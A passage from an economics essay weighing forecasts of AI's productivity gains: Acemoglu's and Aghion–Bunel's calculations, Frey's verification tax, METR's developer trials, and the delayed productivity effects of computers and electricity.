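| Spending on reorganization | Can stay low, because agents do part of the work | Has to rise well before productivity does |

McAfee also expects cheap, easy-to-use AI to help small companies catch up with large ones and to revive productivity growth in industries where it has slowed, such as retail, transportation and durable-goods manufacturing. Peng ranks industries that are already digital higher. Early gains among small retailers or trucking firms would therefore be good evidence that AI needs less reorganization than computers did.

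Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. But the bet is a poor test of how soon generative AI will raise productivity, because he could win even if the technology added nothing before 2030. Imas reports that, by the economist Jason Furman's count, productivity grew by 2.2% a year over the first six years. Brynjolfsson would then need only about 1.2% a year over the last four, which is less than the 1.5% of 2007–19.

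## The case that AI's gains will be smaller

Peng and McAfee disagree about how long AI's productivity gains will take, but both expect them to be substantial. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a 2024 Nobel laureate, expects smaller gains. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. During the boom of 1995–2004, TFP grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than in the two decades before, enough to produce an extra gain of that size in about seven months. If Acemoglu is right, AI's gains will be too small for it to matter much whether they arrive in 2030 or 2037.

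### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks. He relies on Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by the saving times the activity's share of GDP. If trucking made up 5% of GDP and became 10% cheaper to provide, TFP would rise by 0.5%. To apply the theorem to AI, he therefore needs the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them.

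He reaches the share of tasks in two steps. Tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. AI therefore affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy. On those tasks it cuts labor costs by 27%. Labor makes up only 53.5% of what the tasks cost, and the rest goes to capital such as buildings and equipment, so total costs fall by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying the two results gives

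TFP gain = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

Of every $100 of GDP, $20 comes from tasks exposed to AI, including $4.60 from tasks that firms automate within the decade. Labor accounts for $2.46 of that $4.60, and AI saves 27% of the labor cost, or about 66 cents.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms buy more capital when it becomes more productive. If capital's share of income is 0.4 and capital grows in line with output, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by 0.66/0.6 = 1.1%. Acemoglu's own estimates of the GDP gain range from 1% to 1.5%.

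He thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because most experiments have tested AI on easy, well-defined tasks. Drafting a press release, for example, has a clear goal and a result that is easy to judge. AI's savings are likely to be smaller on harder work, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to about 0.55%, the figure he gave in June 2026 to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

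### Which input matters most

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's result. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, where Acemoglu is a director, compares the two calculations. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
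|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of these profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | | | 6.8% |

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Labor's share hardly matters here, while exposure matters most because the economists disagree about it most, by a factor of three.

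The formula can also help separate the size of the gains from their timing. The 23% is largely a forecast of how far adoption will get in ten years. If firms eventually automate every exposed task, Acemoglu's other inputs give a TFP gain of 0.20 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 2.9%. The extra TFP growth of 1995–2004 added up to about 10%, though not all of it came from computers. On his assumptions, AI's gains would never match those of the computer boom. This is the best argument for treating timing as secondary.

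Applying the same step to Aghion and Bunel's inputs gives 13.7%, more than the computer boom produced. Whether AI eventually matches the computer therefore depends on how much work it can do and how much cheaper it makes that work, while the speed of adoption determines only when the gains arrive.

### How well the inputs have aged

Acemoglu got the 27% by averaging the results of two early experiments. The gain was 14% in the call-center study, and in the other experiment ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on short writing tasks by 40%. His 23% came from research on computer vision (software that interprets images), not language models.

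The exposure figure is based on 2023 ratings of thousands of job tasks. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that the broad measure counted a task as exposed if extra software built on a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, used the same ratings and got an average of 35%, so the figure was open to dispute even then.

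AI has since become much more capable. The assistants in the early experiments suggested replies or wrote short texts. Agents such as Codex now take on tasks that would take a person a full working day. An agent that completes a whole task can save far more than 27% of the labor cost, although someone may still have to check the result.

Acemoglu has nevertheless kept his forecast. In a July 2026 essay for The Humanist Review, a magazine from Microsoft's AI division, he repeated that AI would replace about 5% of what people do within ten years and add about 1.5% to GDP. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* quotes him calling the 5% "no more than a guesstimate". According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, he concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He still thinks the forecast is holding up, because firms have few ready-made applications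 they can adopt easily.

These two observations affect different parts of the formula. Better models raise exposure and cost savings, which determine the eventual size of the gains. A shortage of applications lowers the share of tasks that firms automate within ten years. Acemoglu now bases that share on how electricity and computers spread, and judges that firms will automate only a quarter of the exposed work in a decade. His ten-year forecast could therefore be accurate because firms are slow to automate, even if the eventual gain is much larger than 2.9%.

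In April 2026 he also argued that the gains would be delayed. Hemmadi (2026), in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*, reports him as saying that widespread automation will not come in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Lichtenberg that truly huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), which he doubts is near.

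*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper covering the years to 2030, shows how much depends on that judgment. In its modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, firms use it in 20% of the cases where they could, and costs in those cases fall by about 26%. These inputs and the resulting TFP gain of 0.7% are close to Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, the three inputs are 50%, 60% and 55%, and TFP rises by 13.4% in six years. Each input is at most three times its modest value, yet the gain is almost 20 times as large. The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper does not establish which is likely.

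### New products and faster research

Acemoglu's formula measures the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. It leaves out new products, as well as any speedup in research, which could raise productivity growth year after year.

Bontadini and colleagues try to include research. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces software, research, designs and other commercial knowledge, and a downstream sector, which uses them to make everything else. AI raises productivity upstream, and the cheaper knowledge leads downstream firms to invest in more of it. The upstream sector accounts for 10% to 15% of GDP in advanced economies. If it made up an eighth of the economy and AI raised its TFP growth by 4 percentage points a year, TFP growth across the economy would rise by half a point a year, before any effect downstream.

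Their central estimate is that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labor productivity growth, and about 0.3 points in Europe. Even the US gain would be smaller than the one after 1995, when growth in output per hour rose by 1.7 points, although it could last longer. The estimate also depends on recent trends in software and other intangible investment, much of which had little to do with AI. It is therefore more useful for judging how much Acemoglu's method might leave out than for predicting how much AI will raise productivity.

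Acemoglu agrees that new kinds of work could bring large gains. He told Lichtenberg that AI would raise productivity most if it let people do things they could not do before, and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded demand for news. He complains that developers concentrate on replacing workers instead. He particularly fears what he calls "so-so automation", which cuts jobs but barely raises productivity. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) cites self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus as examples. If AI took over 30% of the economy's tasks but made them only 2% cheaper, TFP would rise by just 0.6%, about what he predicts from much less automation.

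### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the University of Oxford, explains why the cost savings might stay small even as AI improves. He argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) that computers and the internet sped up calculation and information retrieval. People could just use the faster method. Someone could type a wrong number into a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet did the arithmetic correctly, so nobody had to redo the sums by hand.

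AI produces the work itself, such as a legal brief or a piece of code, and it can make mistakes that look plausible. Where someone is accountable for the outcome, its output is only a draft. Frey calls the effort of checking it the "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved in producing the draft minus the time spent checking it, and checking takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to make less necessary. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for fabricated citations in a bankruptcy filing, which the opposing lawyers had found and the firm's own reviewers had missed.

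In Acemoglu's formula, the time workers spend checking AI's output (the "verification tax") reduces the 27% saving in labor costs. If checking used up half of that saving, the ten-year productivity gain would fall from 0.66% to 0.33%, and probably further, because some tasks would no longer be worth automating.

More reliable AI should reduce the tax. Suppose that checking a document costs $200 and an error that slips through costs $10,000. If 5% of drafts contain such an error, skipping the check costs $500 on average, so checking saves money. At an error rate of 1%, skipping it costs $100, and the firm is better off checking only a sample. But Frey points out that mistakes become more expensive as AI starts to act on its own. If an agent moves money and an error costs $100,000, checking every transaction is worthwhile even at a 1% error rate.

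Frey slightly overstates the contrast between AI and computers. He writes that information found online was the same as what a library would have had, but the web also contained much that no library would have stocked, and readers had to learn what to trust. His contrast holds up better for calculation, where computers made checking almost unnecessary.

He draws on *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which models AI's spread in terms of two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, agents can do more work that nobody can afford to check, and human verification, not intelligence, becomes the limit on growth. The problem can get worse over time if firms stop hiring juniors because AI does the routine work,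 since fewer people will gain the experience they need to check it later.

The model does not fully support Frey's forecast of weak productivity growth. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to deploy AI without proper checks, because the firm gets the savings while others bear much of the risk. Measured output would then rise quickly while hidden errors piled up, and productivity statistics could look excellent for years. They also describe a better outcome, in which firms and governments invest in verification and AI brings very large gains. They assume that the cost of verification falls slowly, so experiments are needed to test how far that holds.

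### What METR found, and what it found later

As evidence that checking can cancel out the whole gain, Frey cites a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Frey attributes this largely to time spent on prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

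Frey does not mention an update that METR (2026) published in February, ten weeks before his article. METR had begun a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and it eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

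METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR also had trouble measuring time, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. It concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only weak evidence of how much faster.

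Other trials had found gains even with older tools. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. In a trial at Google, developers with AI took 21% less time. The 19% slowdown was thus a result for experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and Frey should not have used it as a general measure of the verification tax.

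Even in these trials, AI's output still needed checking and repair. In the experiments with 5,000 developers, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the additional code needed more repair. A 2023 study of 758 consultants found the same problem outside programming. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 25% faster and did better work on tasks within its abilities, but on a task beyond them, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it because they trusted confident but wrong answers.

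### Can machines do the checking?

Frey accepts that AI speeds up work whose results are easy to test. The range of such work can change. Developers can have software run thousands of tests on new code, so a person needs to look only at the failures.

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows that AI can reduce checking even in medicine, one of the fields where Frey expects the tax to be high. Two radiologists normally read each scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI took 61,248 readings, compared with 109,692 without it, or fewer than 1.2 per woman instead of about two. Radiologists using AI also found more cancers, 338 compared with 262, without a higher rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the screening missed, numbered 82 with AI and 93 without it.

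But Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because two models may have the same blind spots. Suppose one model makes an error in 5% of its drafts, and a second model that checks them usually misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of drafts will contain an undetected error. If the second model shares the first one's weaknesses and misses six in ten of its errors, 3% will. A firm can tell which case it is in only by comparing the results with something more reliable than either model.

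Doctors can check mammogram readings against outcomes, because a missed cancer eventually shows up. Programmers can check code when they can specify what it should do. A mistake in a merger agreement or a business strategy may take years to appear, and it may never be clear whether the advice was at fault. AI can check the citations in a legal brief against a database, which would have prevented Sullivan & Cromwell's embarrassment, but verifying that the brief makes the best argument for the client is much harder.

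The law can also require a person to check a machine's work, however reliable the machine is. Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who makes lawyers certify that they have verified any text drafted by AI. He expects AI's potential to remain limited until regulators, insurers, courts and professional bodies decide what checking is sufficient. This part of his argument is more about a delay in AI's gains than about their size, since such rules can change once there is good evidence. That evidence can take years to gather. The Swedish researchers published their first results in 2023, but their full results, including the cancers found between screenings, came out only in 2026.

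## How long computers took to raise productivity

Peng, McAfee and Acemoglu all cite the computer's record, and Peng takes her 15-year lag from it. But that figure depends on which computer the count starts from, and economists still disagree about how much computers contributed to the productivity boom of 1995–2004.

### Where the count starts

Businesses had been buying computers for 30 years when IBM launched its PC in 1981. The table shows the wait from each of five possible starting points to the productivity speedup of 1995–96, and the year reached by adding the same wait to 2022, when ChatGPT launched.

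| Start | Years to 1995–96 | Same wait from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial mainframes, 1951 | 44–45 | 2066–67 |
| Microprocessor, 1971 | 24–25 | 2046–47 |
| Mass-market home computers, 1977 | 18–19 | 2040–41 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 14–15 | 2036–37 |
| Commercial internet, about 1995 | 0–1 | 2022–23 |

In *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson dates the start of modern information technology even earlier, to Bell Labs' invention of the transistor in 1947.

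The year the wait ended is a little uncertain too. Output per hour was still growing slowly in 1995, which supports the later year. But *The AI Moment?* (2026), a speech by San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly, cites research on revised data that puts the start of the acceleration before 1995. An earlier start would shorten every wait in the table.

A fair comparison has to start both technologies at the same stage. Daly traces AI to the research of the 1940s and 1950s, so the mainframe of 1951 would be a poor match for ChatGPT, which was released about 70 years into AI's history. The microprocessor is also a poor match, because it was a component that engineers had to build into products before offices could use it.

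ChatGPT was a finished product that brought an older technology to millions of people, much as the small computers of 1977 and 1981 did. The 1977 machines, such as the Apple II, sold largely to homes, schools and enthusiasts, while companies bought the 1981 IBM PC in bulk. Spending data also fit 1981 better. Computers made up 0.8% of the value of US business equipment and buildings in 1970, 0.9% in 1980 and 1.8% by 1985. The change is less clear in the computing power that firms owned, which was already growing by about 35% a year in the late 1970s.

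The internet also resembles ChatGPT in that it reached many people through computers they already had. But it came too late to have started the boom, and its direct effect was small for some years. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10%. This saved $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year if the saving built up over four years.

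The IBM PC is therefore the best match of the five, followed by the home computers of 1977. Peng's figure of 15 years is reasonable, but counting from 1977 would give 19 years, which is also defensible.

### Too few computers to matter

Stephen Oliner of the Federal Reserve Board and Daniel Sichel, then at the Brookings Institution, doubted that there was any delay to explain. In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), they asked how much growth anyone should have expected from computers.

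They used the growth-accounting formula and gave computers a term of their own:

contribution of computers = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock.

Nobody observes the income computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it from what a computer has to earn to be worth buying. Between 1970 and 1992, a business could make about 12.3% a year on capital in general. A computer also lost about 24.3% of its value each year as better models appeared. A $1,000 computer therefore had to bring in $366 a year, compared with $154 for $1,000 of other equipment or buildings.

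Even at that rate, computers earned only 0.6% of business income, because firms owned so few of them by value. The stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year, so their contribution was 0.006 × 27.6, or about 0.16 percentage points a year. Productivity growth had slowed by about 1.5 points in the early 1970s, far too much for computers to offset. Most of the 0.16 points went to replacing obsolete machines, and after subtracting that, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution at 0.06 points.

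They then tried assumptions more favorable to computers. An early study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had put the return on computers at large firms at 81% a year, more than twice the rate in the basic calculation. Applying that return to the whole economy raised computers' contribution to 0.35 points for 1987–91. Adding software and computer staff to the basic calculation, without the higher return, gave 0.40 points for 1987–93.

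On this account, computers could start paying for themselves in the year firms bought them without visibly raising national productivity, because they made up just 2% of the capital stock in 1993. Oliner and Sichel expected that share to stay small and concluded that rapid growth in computer purchases would probably not bring a big pickup in productivity by itself.

The pickup came within two years. Oliner and Sichel updated their estimates in 2000 and found that computer hardware was contributing more than twice as much as before.

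| Computer hardware | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of the stock, per year | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution to output growth, points per year | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The share of income rose by less than a third between the last two periods, while the growth rate of the stock doubled. Had the share stayed at 1.4%, the faster growth alone would have raised the contribution to about 0.5 points. Firms were buying more computers because prices had fallen so quickly. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) report in *Raising the Speed Limit* that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 15% a year in 1990–95 and by 28% a year in 1995–98. This evidence supports Peng's point about expensive components more than it supports the explanation that computers had been accumulating slowly since 1981.

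Growth accounting can't test whether firms took years to learn to use their computers, because it assumes that computers earn a normal return. If a firm bought a thousand PCs and left them in their boxes, the method would still count them as contributing to growth and subtract the same amount from TFP.

A different assumption can even turn the estimated contribution of computers negative. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve Board, assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, and estimated that hardware had reduced output growth by 0.27 percentage points a year in 1985–98. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated the cost of this disruption. His model implied that spending on training and support would drop sharply once the buying boom ended, but old computer systems need a lot of support too.

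### Output that nobody counted

Another possibility is that computers raised output but statisticians missed it. For example, cash machines let bank customers withdraw money at midnight, but official output figures may include little or none of the value of that convenience.

Oliner and Sichel tested how much of the productivity slowdown unrecorded output could explain. They assumed that statisticians missed a dollar of computers' output for every dollar recorded. This doubled computer hardware's estimated contribution to growth, from 0.16 to 0.32 percentage points a year. The extra 0.16 points would account for about a tenth of the slowdown.

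Much of what computers produce is also an input for other businesses. If a bank uses computers to serve a carmaker better, the benefit should show up in the price or number of cars, even if statisticians measure the banking badly. Financial services sold to final customers, excluding insurance, accounted for only 3.3% of GDP in 1992. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse, and statisticians had missed improvements long before the PC. In 1961, a government-commissioned review of price statistics raised concerns about television sets, synthetic fabrics and drugs.

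Still, measurement explains more of the puzzle than this test suggests. Statisticians later revised growth in 1989–95 upward, so economists in the mid-1990s were trying to explain slower growth than today's statistics show.

Errors could also have exaggerated the boom. Stephen Roach, then chief economist at Morgan Stanley, argued that computers let office workers put in more hours that nobody recorded. If he was right, output per hour in the late 1990s grew more slowly than the official figures show.

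### The factory and the electric motor

The best-known account of the delay, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990), compares the computer with electric power, which had also seemed to do little for productivity at first. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the comparison five years before the computer boom, so he did not tailor it to explain the boom.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried its motion to each machine. Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and within two years some factories were using electric motors. Yet by 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

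*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) gives the fullest explanation of why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Owners rarely had a financial reason to tear down plants that still worked. Many who did buy motors used each one to turn a section of the old shafting, which drove a group of machines. This "group drive" let them keep their buildings and layout, but it gave up most of the benefits of electricity.

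The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building. Managers could place machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, so materials moved through faster and with less backtracking. They could also change one department without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) likewise found that energy savings mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same labor and capital.

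The real price of electricity also fell substantially from about 1914–17, as large regional utilities replaced small local plants. By 1919, electricity supplied just over half of the power in US manufacturing, and by 1929 nearly 80%. TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.2% a year in 1909–19 to 5.3% in 1919–29. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

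The history of electricity suggests that widespread use of a new technology isn't enough by itself to raise productivity. Electricity's share of factory power rose from under 5% to over 50% between 1900 and 1919, yet TFP hardly grew in the 1910s. The First World War may account for some of the delay, since it disrupted investment in new plants.

Changes in the labor market, along with electricity, contributed to the surge in the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. Employers became choosier about hiring and kept their workers longer. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes coincided with the spread of unit drive.

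How long electricity took to raise productivity is as hard to determine as how long the computer took. Daly counts nearly 100 years from Michael Faraday's experiments around 1830. The delay is 38 years if counted from the power stations of 1881 to 1919, when Goldman Sachs dates the start of the productivity boom. David compared those power stations to the memory chip and the microprocessor of about 1970, which would give the computer a delay of about 25 years. In a longer version of his paper, David (1989) cautioned that the analogy has many limitations if taken very literally.

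Countries that electrified later did it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. In Japan, electrification was more complete by 1930 than in the United States, partly because small workshops went straight to electric motors without installing steam engines first. According to David and Wright, latecomers moved faster because they could copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. A US lag may therefore be a poor guide to how long other countries will wait for productivity gains.

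### How much of the boom came from computers

By 2000, Oliner and Sichel credited computers with about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity. Growth in output per hour had risen by 1.05 percentage points between 1991–95 and 1996–99. They attributed 0.46 points of that rise to the ICT equipment and software that businesses had bought, and 0.26 points to greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them.

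Very little of that two-thirds is a delayed gain from reorganizing work. The 0.46 points are the normal return on new equipment, and the 0.26 points came from the factories that made computers. Efficiency gains in the production of other chips added 0.11 points. The benefits of better-organized offices and shops would appear mainly in TFP growth in the rest of the economy, which contributed 0.32 points, less than a third of the acceleration. That figure also includes other efficiency improvements.

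Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, an economist at the New York Fed, found a similar acceleration using a somewhat broader measure of output. Comparing 1990–95 with 1995–98, they attributed 0.49 points to capital deepening and 0.63 to TFP, while slower improvement in workforce skills subtracted 0.12. They traced much of the TFP gain to the industries that made ICT. Finance and other services had invested heavily in computers, but their productivity was still growing slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh saw little evidence that productivity gains in making ICT were spilling over to the industries that used it.

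Data on individual industries up to 1999 changed that picture. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (Stiroh, 2001 working paper; revised version published 2002) divided the economy into 61 industries and compared their productivity growth in 1987–95 and 1995–99. The 26 industries that used ICT most intensively contributed 0.66 percentage points to the national acceleration. The two that produced ICT contributed 0.16 points, and the other 33 contributed 0.08.

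Stiroh's study is better evidence than growth accounting because it did not assume that computers were productive. Productivity growth accelerated by about 1 percentage point more in the ICT-intensive industries than in the others. Industries that had built up their ICT fastest in the early 1990s also had faster productivity growth in the late 1990s, even after he allowed for their earlier growth and their other investment. This timing fits a lag of a few years between investment and gain, as in Peng's industry panel, though here too better management could explain part of the gain.

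### The doubters

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepted that making computers had become far more productive but doubted that using them had raised productivity much. In *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he argued that computers and the internet fell short of electricity and the other great inventions of the late 19th century. He also thought that much of the acceleration in productivity was cyclical, since productivity usually grows faster when the economy is expanding strongly.

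Gordon's calculation implies that computers did hardly anything to speed up productivity growth in the almost nine-tenths of the economy outside durable-goods manufacturing. Productivity there grew 0.86 percentage points a year faster in 1995–99 than its 1972–95 trend. He attributed 0.63 points to the business cycle, 0.14 to changes in how statisticians measured prices and 0.05 to the quality of labor, which left 0.04 points for an increase in the trend.

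Growth accounting implied that capital deepening had added 0.33 points outside durable manufacturing. If so, the trend in total factor productivity there must have fallen by 0.29 points. Gordon found it more plausible that businesses in this part of the economy were earning almost no return on their computers.

Stiroh replied that a business cycle should lift industries regardless of how much ICT they use, whereas the heavy users had gained most. Productivity growth also should have collapsed in the recession of 2001 if the boom had been mostly cyclical. Output per hour instead rose by 2% over the four quarters of that year and by 4.3% in 2002. Layoffs after the dot-com crash may have inflated the 2002 figure, but Gordon's estimate of the cyclical part now looks too high.

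The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, raised a different objection in 2001. It found that almost all of the net acceleration in productivity growth after 1995 came from six sectors: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecoms, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In retail, it gave much of the credit to Walmart, whose large stores and efficient logistics forced competitors to improve. Computers helped Walmart track its stock, but competition and good management also raised productivity. Hotels and retail banks also spent heavily on ICT, but their productivity growth did not pick up.

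Stiroh found faster productivity growth in nearly two-thirds of his industries. Six large sectors can still account for almost the whole net gain if gains and losses elsewhere roughly cancel out. Stiroh's *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?* (2001) also names wholesale and retail trade as heavy investors in ICT. The disagreement is over whether computers would have done much for those sectors without a competitor like Walmart.

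In 2014, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors studied manufacturing outside the computer industry. They found little evidence that, after the late 1990s, productivity grew faster in industries that relied heavily on information and communications technology than in others. Where output per hour did grow faster, output fell and employment fell even more.

That is surprising if computers made production cheaper, because a factory with lower costs should be able to lower its prices and sell more. A shrinking industry can raise its output per hour just by closing its least productive plants. The study weakens the claim that computers eventually raised productivity wherever firms installed enough of them, though it does not rule out large gains in shops and warehouses.

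### Returns that grew over time

Company data can show more easily than national or industry figures whether computers did little for productivity at first because they were too small a part of the economy or because firms were slow to master them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed about 600 large US firms from 1987 to 1994 in *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, an early version of a paper they published in 2003.

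"Computing Productivity: Firm-Level Evidence" compared growth in firms' computer capital with growth in their output and productivity. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as expected from their cost. Over five to seven years, according to the published version, the contribution was up to five times as large.

The one-year result supports Oliner and Sichel, because computers were already earning a normal return in the late 1980s, when Solow could not see their effect in the productivity statistics. The longer-term result supports David, because firms seem to have gained much more from their computers after they had time to change how they worked. A delay of five to seven years within a firm is broadly consistent with Peng's estimate of about eight years for an industry.

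Part of the increase may be a statistical effect. Records of a company's computers contain errors, which obscure the link between computers and productivity more over one year than over seven, because the true change in one year is small. The sample also consisted of large firms, which could afford consultants and new systems more easily than small businesses.

Both accounts can be partly right about the 15 years. Computers were a small part of the economy in the 1980s, which limited their effect even where they worked well, and many firms had not yet learned to make full use of them. Cheap chips then led firms to buy computers much faster in the late 1990s, when some had already had years to adapt.

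### Two cases, and how they ended

Electricity and the computer show that a technology can go more than a decade without a visible effect on national productivity and then have a large one. A few years without a visible gain therefore don't prove that AI will fail. Nor are the two cases evidence that AI will succeed, because economists chose to study them for their eventual effect on productivity and rarely study technologies that never had one.

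Two cases are also too few to establish a normal waiting time or to show that waits are getting shorter. The wait was 38 years for electricity, counting from the first power stations, and 15 years for computers, counting from the IBM PC, but other reasonable starting points give anything from about 18 years to nearly 100.

The mechanisms are more useful than the dates. In both the 1920s and the 1990s, productivity growth picked up after the technology had become much cheaper and some firms had redesigned their work around it. AI has already largely met the first condition. But the technology's effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time. Immigration ended before the surge of the 1920s, and Daly notes that deregulation, globalization and stable food and energy prices helped the US economy in the 1990s.

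Neither boom lasted much longer than the time businesses took to adjust to it. TFP growth in US manufacturing fell from 5.3% a year in the 1920s to just under 2% in 1929–37, a period that includes the Great Depression. The computer boom faded after about 2004. One possible reason is that, in growth accounting, computers' contribution to growth depends on how fast the stock of computers is growing. Firms that already own plenty of computers can keep using them productively while adding little to growth.

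Forecasters missed both the start and the end of the computer boom. In 1994, Oliner and Sichel expected no big pickup. In 2000, they suspected that a sizable part of ICT's boost would persist for several years, and for a few years it did. In 2008, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh knew that growth had slowed and that ICT had become less important since the crash of 2000, but they still projected private-sector productivity growth of about 2.4% a year for the next decade. Nonfarm business productivity grew by an average of 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

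## Why measured productivity can fall before it rises

Peng warns that AI's gains may be slow to appear in the statistics because she found a productivity J-curve, an early dip followed by a rise, in her industry panel. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains such a dip mainly as an accounting error. Firms that adopt a new technology spend much of their time building assets that statisticians don't count, so they seem to produce less than they do. A firm may also actually produce less for a while because the new technology disrupts its work. Measured productivity falls in both cases, but the economy loses output only in the second.

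### A build-up year and a payoff year

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a company that wants its customers to order online. While its staff develop the ordering system and teach customers to use it, they make fewer goods for sale. The company ends the year with valuable software, skills and habits, but little of that appears on its balance sheet, so it seems to have produced less with the same labor. Once the system is running, the company sells more with the same staff and machines. Statisticians credit the increase to productivity because they have no record of the assets that produced it.

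Suppose an insurer with $1,000 of output a year buys $100 of hardware. Peng's ratio for ICT is $1.70 of intangibles per dollar of hardware, so the insurer also needs $170 of intangibles, about $113 in software and databases and $57 in reorganization.

Official statistics count part of the $170, because US national accounts treat software as investment, including programs that firms write for their own use. If they include all of the $113, they miss only the $57 of reorganization, which is a third of the total and the figure used in the table. They probably miss somewhat more, because much of the work on a database is staff cleaning up records as part of their ordinary jobs. If a fifth of the $113 is also missed, the uncounted amount rises to about $80.

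It also assumes that the insurer's own staff build all the intangibles, which takes $170 worth of their time away from customers. From the following year, each asset yields 30% of its cost annually, enough to cover wear and a normal return.

| | Before | Build-up year | Payoff year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for customers | $1,000 | $830 | $1,081 |
| Software and databases built | – | $113 | – |
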